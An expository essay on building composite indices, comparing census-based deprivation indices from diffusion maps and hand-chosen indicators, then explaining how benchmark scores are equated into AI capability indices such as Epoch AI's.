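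### Colleges, prisons, military bases and deprivation

If a group of tracts is tightly linked within itself but has few links to the rest of the network, an eigenvector can give large scores to that group and scores near zero to everything else. The first three eigenvectors of the US census did this. Ghafourian and colleagues looked up the tracts with large scores and found universities for the first eigenvector, prisons and detention centres for the second, and military bases for the third. These places probably stand out partly because the census counts people in dormitories, cells and barracks separately from ordinary households.

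The fourth eigenvector looked more like an index of deprivation. Affluent areas, country clubs and retirement homes had negative scores, while areas that the researchers recognised as deprived had positive scores. It highlighted the Mississippi valley, South Texas and California's Central Valley, which are well known for deprivation, as well as many Native American reservations that a conventional poverty index did not. The sharpest divide was between very affluent tracts and all the others.

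To test this reading, the researchers compared the scores with an existing index for Los Angeles County. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two indices put all places in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.84, which is strong for scores from a census that didn't ask about income. The researchers describe the Los Angeles index as income-based and cite an earlier version of CalEnviroScreen as its source, but don't specify which of the tool's several measures they used. The test covers only one county, chosen because it had a detailed index, so it doesn't show how well the scores would match local measures elsewhere, such as in rural Kentucky.

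Ghafourian and colleagues also list outside statistics from the American Community Survey for the ten tracts at each end of their index. The medians are less reassuring.

| Median of ten tracts | Most deprived | Least deprived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults over 25 with a bachelor's degree | 3.5% | 36.7% |
| Residents below the poverty level | 22.7% | 6.7% |
| Household income | $52,585 | $36,508 |
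| People over 16 in the labour force | 68.8% | 18.1% |

Education and poverty differ in the expected direction, but household income is higher in the "most deprived" tracts, and far more of their residents work or are looking for work. This is probably because most of the "least deprived" tracts are retirement communities, whose residents may live comfortably on savings with little income. The researchers argue, fairly, that income is a poor measure nationally because prices vary from place to place. They also argue that the index has found something common to different forms of deprivation, but at its extremes it may partly be separating retired people from working families. The 20 tracts are a tiny and unusual sample, so this doesn't invalidate the result for Los Angeles, but it suggests that "deprivation" is only an approximate name for what the fourth eigenvector measures.

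### The earlier work on Bristol

The US researchers looked for deprivation from the start and went through the eigenvectors until they found it, but Barter and Gross (2018), in *Manifold Cities*, had already found it without looking for it. They applied the same method to the 2011 UK census for Bristol and its surroundings, which had 1,450 columns for 3,490 small areas of about 100 households each, and kept ten links per area instead of nine. They were reacting against the approach of the Office for National Statistics, which had cut the same columns to 60 before sorting areas into types. They thought this discarded most of the data and let in the biases of whoever chose the 60.

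The first eigenvector had its highest values around university campuses, halls of residence and the student districts of Bristol and Bath. The second was high on council estates (public housing). Barter and Gross took it as an indicator of poverty and said they hadn't expected deprivation to feature so prominently. The UK census doesn't ask about income, so the pattern must have come from many other answers that tend to go together in poor areas.

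Because one census column counts the households that rent from the council, the method might simply have rediscovered that column. Barter and Gross therefore removed it and reran the analysis, and the second eigenvector barely changed. They also looked at Knowle West, an area of Bristol where a factory closed in 1990 with the immediate loss of 5,000 jobs. Only a moderate share of households there rented from the council, because many poor families lived in privately owned homes, but the eigenvector still placed it among the most deprived areas. An index based only on council housing would have underestimated its deprivation.

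These checks depended on maps and local knowledge. *Data-Driven Socio-Economic Deprivation Prediction via Dimensionality Reduction* (Goo, 2023), a project that Gross supervised, compared the eigenvector numerically with England's official index. The Pearson correlation was above 0.7. Of the 667 larger areas that the official index uses in and around Bristol, 52 were among the most deprived tenth in the country, and the eigenvector correctly identified 38 of them. A random choice of 52 areas would have included about four.

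The eigenvector matched the official figures for income, employment, health and education much better than those for crime, barriers to housing and the living environment. Goo attributes this to the lack of census questions about crime, house prices and the local environment. Using every column prevents a researcher from leaving out an inconvenient one, but it can't add subjects the census didn't cover.

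Beier repeated the Bristol analysis with 1,770 columns and a slightly different measure of similarity, and found much the same pattern. The second eigenvector again tracked financial circumstances, with a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of cars per resident, for example. But Beier interpreted the first eigenvector as measuring education more than students. Its rank correlation with the share of students was 0.31, compared with more than 0.88 for several measures of higher qualifications. The original interpretation arose because student districts are at the top of the scale, but the number of students explains little across the other areas.

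The leading eigenvectors also depend on which places are included. Xiu and Chen (2023), in *Unravelling the variations of the society of England and Wales*, analysed all 181,408 small areas in the two countries. Their first eigenvector tracked urbanisation, the second concentrations of skilled workers, and the third prisons. They measured similarity by rank correlation instead of distance, which may explain some of the difference from Bristol, but it would still be a mistake to assume that the second eigenvector always represents poverty.

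### Would a simpler method do as well?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to reduce many columns to a few. It computes a weighted sum of the standardised columns:

component = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ

Principal component analysis sets the weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ so that the scores spread out as much as possible while the squared weights add up to 1. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Suppose two standardised columns, the share of households with a car and the share that own their home, have a correlation of 0.6. The first component gives them equal weight and accounts for 80% of the total variation, so replacing the two numbers for each place with one loses only 20%.

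With PCA, anyone can see from the weights how much each column contributes. The diffusion map has no such weights, because its scores come from the network and not directly from the columns. But PCA can only find straight-line patterns in the data, and Barter and Gross point out that it relies on the distances between all pairs of places, including the large distances, which they distrust. If places lie along a horseshoe, PCA tends to treat the two tips as close together, while the diffusion map follows the curve and puts them at opposite ends.

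In Los Angeles, Ghafourian and colleagues found that PCA had a rank correlation of only 0.58 with the existing index, against 0.84 for the diffusion map. The comparison looks somewhat uneven. They selected the diffusion map's fourth eigenvector because it looked like deprivation, but for PCA their appendix describes only the first component, which "picks up traces of deprivation". A later PCA component might have correlated better.

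The results from Bristol give some support to this suspicion. Beier ran PCA on the census there and found both main patterns in the first two components. The first had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the number of cars, and the second had a rank correlation of 0.86 with higher school certificates. Beier concluded that the patterns may not be curved, and that PCA, the easier method, would have found them. Bristol is one medium-sized city, so the diffusion map may still have an advantage across a country as varied as the United States. A single figure for Los Angeles isn't enough to establish that advantage.

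The US team also tried k-means clustering, which sorted places into 20 groups of similar ones. The group numbers are arbitrary labels, so they don't put the groups in order. The researchers could have ordered the groups to match an existing deprivation index, but there are 20! (about 2.4 quintillion) possible orders, and choosing the best match would have meant taking the ranking from the index they were comparing against.

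### Tracts with missing data

Calculating the distance between two tracts requires a value in every column for both. Ghafourian and colleagues therefore excluded southern tracts with missing values from the network and computed the eigenvectors for the others. They then gave each incomplete tract the scores of the complete tract closest to it on the columns both had.

Barter and Gross had used the same method to extend their Bristol results to other cities. The Scottish census words some questions differently, so for Edinburgh they could match only 231 of the 1,450 columns. They gave each Edinburgh area the score of the Bristol area it most resembled on those columns. The student eigenvector was highest on the campuses of the city's universities, which suggests that a partial record can be enough to find a good match. It also showed a weaker signal at Fettes College, a boarding school whose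 pupils resemble university students in the census.

Copying works if the available columns predict the missing ones well. It can't give an incomplete tract a more extreme score than any complete tract has, so if the most deprived place in the country had gaps in its data, the index would understate its deprivation. With few incomplete tracts, this hardly affects the overall results. Copying would be much harder with AI benchmark scores, because most cells of a score matrix are empty. There may be no model with a full set of scores to copy from, and two models may have few benchmarks in common to compare them on.

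## How much room for choice remained in the census index?

Ghafourian and colleagues list only two choices in their method: how to measure the similarity of two tracts, and how many links each tract keeps. They argue that neither gives a partisan much room to influence the result, and they are probably right. But they also made choices before and after the calculation, and these left more room for influence.

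### The settings of the calculation

Their similarity measure has no adjustable parts, but they could have chosen a different measure, such as the rank correlation that Xiu and Chen used. They call the results "very robust to sensible variations" and say the exact number of links matters little if it is small and the network stays connected. But they give no figures, so readers can't tell how many tracts would move into or out of the most deprived tenth with, say, six or 15 links instead of nine.

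Huynh and colleagues ran a tougher test on CalEnviroScreen. They used a search program that could set the weight of each of the 21 measures anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 and change how the tool scaled and combined them. The program searched for the settings that labelled the most tracts in one party's districts as disadvantaged, and then for those that labelled the fewest. It raised the number by up to 39% and lowered it by up to 34%. Ghafourian and colleagues report no such search on their own index, so only reasoning supports their claim that nobody could steer it.

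The reasoning has some force, because the diffusion map has no weights to adjust. Combining five similarity measures with every threshold from 5 to 20 would give only 80 versions to pick from, while 21 free weights allow endless combinations.

However, a few technical choices can matter a lot. Without using the search program, Huynh and colleagues found that 16% of California's tracts could gain or lose the disadvantaged label depending on how the tool scaled its measures, whether it multiplied or averaged its category scores, and which health measures it included. Changing the scaling alone, from percentile ranks to standardised values, altered 5.3% of the labels. Ghafourian and colleagues also had to choose between these two kinds of scaling. They standardised, as is usual, but don't count this as a choice.

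### What the census contains

The choice of data probably mattered more than any of these settings. Older US censuses had a long form as well as a short one. *Census/ACS Data Subjects* (2017), a guide from MAPC, Boston's regional planning agency, lists education, disability, language and labour force status among the subjects that were not on the short form. Nagaraja (2015) explains in *Deprivation Indices for Census Tracts in Bronx and New York Counties* that the American Community Survey replaced the long form after 2000. The "complete dataset" of 2010 therefore covers only the subjects on a very short questionnaire.

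Ghafourian and colleagues could have run their method on the survey, which, unlike the census, asks about income. They already used it for the statistics on their most and least deprived tracts. There was a good reason to prefer the census, which counts everyone. The survey may reach only a few households a year in a small area, so the Census Bureau pools five years of answers, and the estimates can still be poor. But with the census, income could affect the index only indirectly.

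Removing race cut even more columns, reducing the total from more than 8,500 to 1,385. The U.S. Census Bureau's guide to this dataset, *2010 Census Summary File 1* (2011), shows that one rule removed so many because the file repeats many of its tables for nine racial and ethnic groups. For example, MARIS's *Census 2010 Block Level Sex by Race by Age Data*, a Mississippi state guide, lists 49 columns for a table of sex by age, followed by nine more versions of it. If each version has 49 columns, the rule removed 441 columns and kept 49.

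Without this rule, columns involving race would have dominated the data, and the leading eigenvectors might have tracked segregation. Leaving race out of an index that might guide public spending is easy to defend, but it is still a political judgement, because someone could reasonably argue that a measure of American deprivation should include race. Adding the race columns is probably the first change a partisan would try. The researchers say the method would work with them, but don't report what the index would look like.

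The remaining columns don't cover all subjects equally. Standardising gives every column the same influence on the distance between tracts: for any standardised column, the average squared difference between two randomly chosen tracts is 2. A subject's influence therefore grows with the number of columns it has. Suppose age has 49 columns and home ownership has one. If two tracts differ by a full standard deviation in home ownership and by only 0.2 in each age column, then

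squared distance = 1² + 49 × 0.2² = 1 + 1.96 = 2.96

Age accounts for about two thirds of the total, although the tracts differ far more in home ownership. (Because the method keeps only each tract's closest links, a subject's real influence may not match its share of columns exactly.)

The census file has more tables on some subjects than on others. Counting the tables on race, 259 of the 321 tables available for tracts are about people and 62 are about housing. Social Explorer, a site that publishes census data, lists five tract-level tables that sort the residents of institutions by type, such as college housing, several of them also by sex or age. These extra columns give more influence to colleges, prisons and military bases, the places that the first three eigenvectors picked out. The Census Bureau didn't design its tables to favour any party's idea of deprivation, but the hidden weights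 are still arbitrary. An index of AI models has the same problem if it includes several benchmarks that test nearly the same thing.

### Selecting and naming an eigenvector

Ghafourian and colleagues chose the fourth eigenvector because its map looked like a map of deprivation. A rank correlation of 0.84 across all of Los Angeles County is far too strong to be due to chance, even after picking the most promising of four results. The researchers also admit that naming an eigenvector takes human intuition, and they treat the name as a hypothesis to test.

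The test is weak because it used data from CalEnviroScreen 3.0. Experts chose the measures in that tool, and Huynh and colleagues were able to skew its next version. The index is supposed to avoid expert judgement, but it got its name from its agreement with measures that experts chose.

Two indices with a correlation of 0.84 can also disagree about many individual places. If the two sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 28% of the tracts in the most deprived quarter on one index would be outside that quarter on the other. California directs money to the top quarter, so switching indices could change the funding of more than one in four of the tracts that now receive it.

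The researchers also counted disagreement with other indices as evidence for their own. When the eigenvector gave high scores to Native American reservations that a conventional poverty index had missed, they presented this as an advantage, and it may well be one. But if agreement confirms the index and disagreement shows that it improves on the others, no comparison can count against it. The test would have been fairer if the researchers had named, before anyone looked at the map, some places that a good index must rank as deprived.

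### Poor pensioners or comfortable ones?

The two ends of the ranking show what is at stake in the name. Most of the ten "least deprived" tracts are retirement communities, and four have median household incomes below $30,000. Here are five of the 20 tracts that Ghafourian and colleagues list:

| Tract | Group | Household income | Below poverty level | In labour force | Monthly rent | Home value |
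| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 741.09, Orange County, California | most deprived | $69,688 | 14.2% | 68.6% | $1,401 | $338,600 |
| 1143, Cuyahoga County, Ohio | most deprived | $8,810 | 87.1% | 51.5% | $298 | $31,000 |
| 995.10, Orange County, California | least deprived | $27,223 | 17.3% | 15.3% | $463 | $153,200 |
| 77.46, Palm Beach County, Florida | least deprived | $22,813 | 8.8% | 20.0% | $707 | $47,000 |
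| 3511.03, Contra Costa County, California | least deprived | $72,625 | 4.7% | 20.9% | $1,538 | $529,900 |

The two Orange County tracts are the hardest pair to explain. The tract in the least deprived group has less than half the other's income and a higher poverty rate. Regional price differences can't account for much of this, because both tracts are in the same county.

There is a reasonable case that the index is right about this pair. The retired residents may have paid-off homes as well as savings, and renters in tract 995.10 pay a third of what renters pay in tract 741.09. The higher income in 741.09 may also have to support larger families in crowded homes. Someone who looked only at income would send help to the retired residents, a mistake that an index of living conditions might avoid.

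The other reading is that the index mostly measures old age. The census has many columns on age and on who lives with whom, but none on savings, pensions or health. Retirement communities are alike in the age and household columns, whether their residents are rich or just getting by. The index puts the Palm Beach tract, where a typical home is worth $47,000, at the same extreme as the Contra Costa tract, where one is worth $529,900. If a government used these scores to allocate money, a poor retirement community would be among the last places to get any. This seems the more serious concern, because the favourable reading depends on wealth that the index doesn't measure.

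Age also causes problems in indices built by hand, but their makers can notice them, whereas the diffusion map has no step at which anyone would. The Jarman index, which British researchers developed to identify areas where family doctors have more work, gives its largest weight to elderly people living alone. When Nagaraja adapted the index to New York, areas of Manhattan with more elderly people living alone tended to have lower values on nearly all the other indicators, including unemployment and overcrowding. Nagaraja therefore also calculated a version without this indicator and without the share of people who had recently moved, which conflicted with the others in the same way.

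### Two indices with chosen indicators

England's official index is the more careful of two well-known examples. McLennan, Noble and colleagues (2025) give the reasons for its design in *The English Indices of Deprivation 2025 Technical Report*. They would rather measure whether people can afford necessities such as an adequate diet, but no data exist for small areas, so they use low income instead. They try not to count the same people twice within any of the index's seven groups of indicators, but they allow it between groups because being deprived in two ways is worse than being deprived in one. They also transform the scores so that a neighbourhood's good schools don't cancel out its low incomes.

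The diffusion map also settles all these questions, but by accident. Its many cross-tabulated columns happen to count the same residents repeatedly.

McLennan and colleagues also include an appendix on indicators they considered and left out. The ministry consulted users in 2022, before the update. MHCLG's *ID 2025 Research Report* has an appendix on combining the seven groups with different weights, so a council that thinks crime should count for more than 9.3% can work out the effect.

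The main American example shows how badly an index with chosen indicators can go wrong. The Area Deprivation Index, which the University of Wisconsin publishes on its Neighborhood Atlas website, combines 17 indicators. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, uses it to adjust some payments to groups of doctors and hospitals. A researcher named Singh derived the weights in 2003 from standardised data, but the Neighborhood Atlas applied them to raw figures, so it multiplied some weights by dollar amounts and others by fractions. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, worked through an example using a fairly deprived value of each indicator:

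| Indicator | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median home value | −0.0688 | $96,800 | −6,660 |
| Median household income | −0.0977 | $36,854 | −3,601 |
| Median rent | −0.0781 | $692 | −54 |
| Share below the poverty level | 0.0977 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Home value and income make up 98.8% of the total, while the 13 indicators not measured in dollars together contribute less than 0.01%. The index therefore placed almost all of Washington, DC, where homes are expensive, among the least deprived 30% of areas in the country. When Petterson standardised the indicators first, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at only 0.72.

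Ghafourian and colleagues did standardise, so their index doesn't have this fault. But a subject's influence in the census index still depends on its number of columns, much as an indicator's influence in the Area Deprivation Index depended on its units. Neither team intended to weight some subjects so heavily.

Choosing indicators by hand doesn't always make the result fragile. *Spatial Measures of Socioeconomic Deprivation* (Hegerty, 2021) built four indices for each of four industrial cities in the Midwest and New York State, using two sets of indicators and two ways of weighting them. All four were highly correlated, and the two versions with six indicators had correlations above 0.99. But the narrower set was part of the broader one, so all four indices shared a core of poverty, unemployment, schooling and food assistance. The result shows only that the details matter little once people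 agree on that core, which a partisan would dispute.

### How the automatic method did against the English index

Goo's comparison with England's official index for the area around Bristol is the best numerical test of the diffusion map. Finding 38 of the 52 most deprived areas is impressive for a method that wasn't designed to look for deprivation. But it missed 14, or 27%, which is too many if funding depends on the result. Gross, who helped develop both census indices, supervised the project, so the test wasn't independent.

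The official index uses larger areas than the Bristol data, so Goo had to combine small areas into larger ones. Averaging the census columns first and then running the diffusion map gave an average correlation of 0.80 with the official 2015 scores for income, employment, health and education. Running the map on the small areas first and then averaging their scores gave 0.88. Goo used the second method for the count of 38. Both orders are reasonable, so this was another choice that affected the result.

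Goo also looked into the misses. One of the 14 areas was the worst of all 667 for crime and eighth worst for its living environment, neither of which the UK census covers. Other areas were mixed. Of the 84 smaller areas within the 14, 20 scored above Goo's threshold for deprivation, but averaging them with better-off neighbours hid this. Goo could trace the first kind of miss because the official index has a separate published ranking for each of its seven groups. The eigenvector provides only one number, so it can't be used to trace misses in this way.

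### Which kind of index is easier to challenge?

The main argument for choosing indicators openly is that people can then challenge them. When Huynh and colleagues objected to California's asthma indicator, they could propose a replacement and show which communities would gain, because California documents its tool in unusual detail. The state's environmental agency has also decided to honour the labels from both the current and previous versions, which Huynh and colleagues estimate cuts the tool's sensitivity to such choices by 41%. A resident of the poorer Orange County tract would have a harder time objecting to the census index. The explanation for the score would be that the tract resembles nine or more others across 1,385 columns, and it's unclear what evidence could rebut that.

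Publishing an index's method lets others find errors but doesn't guarantee that they will be corrected. Petterson reproduced the Area Deprivation Index's rankings almost perfectly and could show what was wrong with the index because its indicators and weights were public. The Neighborhood Atlas researchers had defended the index against earlier critics by pointing to nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles. More than two years after Petterson's paper, *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices* (Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf, 2026) reported that the error was still there. Its replacement index, which also updates the weights and some of the indicators, differs from the published one by at least 20 percentile points in 26% of small areas.

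People also lobby over choices that are left open, and officials can influence an index without meaning to. Huynh told the Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, that developers of such models "are implicitly deciding who gets funding and who doesn't", even if they feel they have no bias. Applying a fixed rule to a whole census protects against an official who quietly swaps one indicator for another, but it protects less against honest mistakes, which are harder to spot when no indicator has a visible weight.

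The makers of an automatic index could reduce this disadvantage. Barter and Gross removed the council housing column in Bristol and showed that the ranking barely changed. Ghafourian and colleagues could do the same with whole subjects. They could remove all the age columns and then all the housing columns, and publish how far each tract moves. Residents of a retirement community could then see whether their tract's score depended on anything besides age.

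## How can scores from many benchmarks be turned into one capability number?

The census researchers gave every column the same influence on their index. The nearest equivalent for AI models would be to pool the items of all benchmarks and work out what share of them each model gets right. But large benchmarks would then drown out small ones. The test set of MMLU has 14,042 questions, while GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, has only 198. Suppose two models take both:

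| | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | All items pooled | Average of the two benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 89.3% | 65% |
| Model B | 88% | 80% | 87.9% | 84% |

Model A scores higher when all the questions are pooled, although B answers twice as many of the hard ones correctly. A's 2-point lead on MMLU amounts to about 281 questions, while B's 40-point lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to only 79. One point on MMLU counts as much as 71 points on GPQA Diamond because MMLU has more questions.

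Averaging by benchmark gives the two tests equal weight and puts B ahead. This works if every model has been tested on every benchmark, but it becomes unreliable when scores are missing, even if developers have hidden none. Suppose model C has been tested only on MMLU and scored 85%. Its average is 85, just above B's, although B scored higher on the only test they share.

The obvious fixes don't help much. Counting the empty cell as zero would treat C as having got every question wrong and cut its average to 42.5. Using only the benchmarks that every model has been tested on would leave very few, because most benchmarks suit a narrow range of models. Old models score near zero on tests hard enough to separate today's best models, which all get nearly full marks on the old tests.

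Another option is to avoid gaps. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used 77 models that anyone can download and run, so less than 1% of the scores were missing. The researchers estimated the rest and applied principal component analysis. The first component was a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, which they interpreted as general capability. But outsiders can't download the leading commercial models, and testing them is expensive, so most collections of scores have many more gaps.

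### One scale for models and benchmarks

Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit papers of different difficulty. Their solution is equating, which means placing scores from different tests on a common scale. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, enough to fill about a fifth of the matrix. Their equation for the score of one model on one benchmark is:

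score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

*C* is the model's latent ability, an unobserved quantity assumed to drive its performance on every benchmark. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise around that point. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For example, σ(−2) is about 0.12, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is about 0.88. Its graph is S-shaped because scores rise steadily with ability, then level off once the benchmark becomes too easy.

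Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and their difficulties are 1 and 3. Model X has taken only the easier one and scored 50%, so its ability equals the difficulty, 1. Model Y has taken only the harder one and scored 12%. The expression inside the brackets must then be −2:

2(*C* − 3) = −2, so *C* = 2

Y is the more able model, although X's score is four times as high. A plain average would rank them the other way round.

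The difficulties are given in this example, but in practice they have to be estimated from the scores of models tested on more than one benchmark. If a third model scored 88% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one, its ability must be one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the harder one's, so the two difficulties are two units apart. This one model is enough to make X and Y comparable, even though they were not tested on any of the same benchmarks.

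With real data, the scores never fit perfectly. Suppose a model scored 80% on the easier benchmark and 20% on the harder one. The first score alone implies an ability of 1.69, and the second alone implies 2.31. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the sum of the squared residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores. Here it gives an ability of 2, which predicts scores of 88% and 12%, so the first prediction is 8 points too high and the second is 8 points too low.

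The real calculation estimates 255 unknown values at once, including an ability for each of the 179 models and a difficulty and a slope for each of the 38 benchmarks. The researchers also added a small penalty for large values. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every test would have no finite ability, because a higher value would always fit slightly better. The calculation takes a few seconds and predicts scores fairly well. The equation explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

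The method works less well for very hard benchmarks. With a slope of 2, a rise in score from 50% to 51% implies a gain in ability of 0.02 units, but a rise from 1% to 2% implies a gain of 0.35. Most models tested on the newest benchmarks score at this flat end of the curve, where a few lucky answers make a big difference to the ability estimate. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

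### Why the scale needs an anchor

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. In the example, model Y had an ability of 2 on a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. If all abilities and difficulties went up by 5, Y's ability would be 7 and the benchmark's difficulty 8, but the predicted score would still be 12%. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would also leave all predictions unchanged. The zero point and unit therefore have to be chosen, as they were for the Celsius scale by assigning values to two fixed points.

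Ho and colleagues therefore anchored the scale to WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. A different anchor would give different numbers, but the ranking would hardly change.

An anchor sets a common scale only if shared benchmarks link all the models. If one group of models had taken only old benchmarks and another only new ones, either group could move up or down the scale without changing any prediction. Benchmarks that both old and new models have taken are therefore especially important. The census network had to stay connected for a similar reason.

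*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much depends on these linking benchmarks. To measure how fast AI prices fall for a given level of capability, Zhu fitted a similar equation to 4,605 scores. Ten benchmarks qualified as links because they had at least ten scores from each side of July 1, 2024, and still separated the newer models. The method fits these ten first and holds their values fixed when estimating everything else, so any fault in them affects the whole scale. Six of the ten showed signs that newer models might have been trained on their questions.

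When Zhu removed those six benchmarks, the ranking of the models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the distances between models changed enough to affect the estimated fall in prices. Under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated fall became much slower. Across all three, with and without the six benchmarks, it ranged from about 29% to 59% a year. An equated index can therefore rank models reliably without reliably measuring the gaps between them.

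Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others. Any poor results they withheld would therefore be missing from the benchmarks that the scale is most sensitive to.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated index that uses the same equation. Although Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product, and its code is public. The index now uses 59 benchmarks, up from 38 in the paper, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports 264 models.

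Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, it uses scores that developers reported. Those 14 benchmarks are mostly old tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, which extend the scale back to weaker models.

This pool is large but doesn't include every result. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It leaves out those without a natural scale from 0 to 100%, such as WebDev Arena, which rates models with Elo scores (ratings calculated from wins and losses, as in chess). The index is therefore somewhere between a curated suite and the complete index the census researchers had in mind. It differs from a press release mainly in that the people who choose the benchmarks don't sell a model.

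Epoch AI adjusts some scores before it fits the equation. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random will get about 25%, so Epoch AI stretches the scale to make 25% count as zero:

adjusted score = (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

A score of 40% then becomes 20%. A similar correction applies at the top of the scale for benchmarks with faulty items. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the items in the three easier tiers had errors, so the highest possible score was 57%, and a model that scored 40% gets about 70% after the adjustment. This assumes that no model gets credit for a faulty item, which seems reasonable for mathematics problems with answers that are hard to guess.

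Many models can run in several settings, for instance with more or less time to think. Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark because it wants to measure the upper end of what a model can do. That aim is defensible, but taking the highest score favours models tested in more settings, because the best of several scores is partly luck. The best setting can also differ between benchmarks, so a model's set of scores may combine results that no single setting could achieve.

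The index includes only models with at least four benchmark scores, and it excludes models released before 2023 because there are too few data on them. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive. A model's value can change slightly even if nobody has tested it again, because a new result for another model may alter the estimated difficulty of a benchmark they share.

### The Bayesian version

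In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026), writing with Emilia Álvarez, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The equation is the same, but the Bayesian method generates thousands of plausible sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, while least squares finds a single best set. A model's published value is its average ability across these sets, and its uncertainty interval covers the middle 90% of those abilities.

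The method needs an assumption about how much scores vary around the prediction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each benchmark its own noise level, *s*, and sets the standard deviation to

2*s*√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the predicted score. If *s* is 0.1, a model with a predicted score of 50% will typically miss it by about 10 points, and one with a predicted score of 90% by about 6. Scores vary less near the ends because they can't go above 100% or below zero.

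Epoch AI now uses two models to fix the scale instead of a benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by definition, so neither has an uncertainty interval. The methodology page also compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
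| Expected score of a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models close to its difficulty better, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a short stretch of the capability scale. If their difficulty varies, the benchmark covers a longer stretch but has fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

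Nobody sets weights for the 59 benchmarks, but the index still has them. How much a score contributes to the estimate of a model's ability depends on how fast the expected score rises with ability, compared with the noise. Squaring that ratio gives roughly

weight = α²μ(1 − μ) / (4*s*²)

If a model scores 50% on both benchmarks and their noise is equal, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML, because its slope is 2.6 times as steep. A benchmark counts only about a fifth as much when a model scores 95% on it as when the model scores 50%. These weights differ for every model, which makes them harder to object to than a published list of percentages. But they follow from how well each benchmark separates models, unlike the hidden weights in the census index.

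Because scores near 0 or 100% carry so little information, the Bayesian version has a stricter entry rule. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, although once it qualifies, all its scores count. The beta distribution used for the noise can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that this choice affects the index. The beta distribution depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100%, and 99.9% and 99.99% are far apart on that scale. It's a little worrying that such a minor setting matters, since the best models are most likely to get perfect scores.

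Other groups have adapted the method. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that Anthropic has published its own version since Claude Mythos Preview, adding results from internal benchmarks. Anthropic showed the values only in a plot, so the post uses values read off the image. More benchmarks should make the estimates more precise, but outsiders can't check the pool of benchmarks, and the developer again chooses what goes into it.

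*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. Only 6% of the cells in its matrix contained scores, an average of about six per model, and at first repeated runs of the calculation gave different answers. The researchers had to add assumptions, such as that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. With these assumptions, the four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did. Part of the reason for using one number is therefore that the data are too sparse to estimate several abilities without added assumptions.

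### An index with no gaps

The company Artificial Analysis avoids equating by running every test itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, each weighted 25%.

| Category | Evaluation | Items | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% |
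| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% |

If Artificial Analysis pooled the items instead, AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, would make up 58% of the index and CritPt less than 1%. The chosen weights prevent this, but they also depend on judgement, and they make one task in AA-Briefcase count about 22 times as much as one in AutomationBench-AA.

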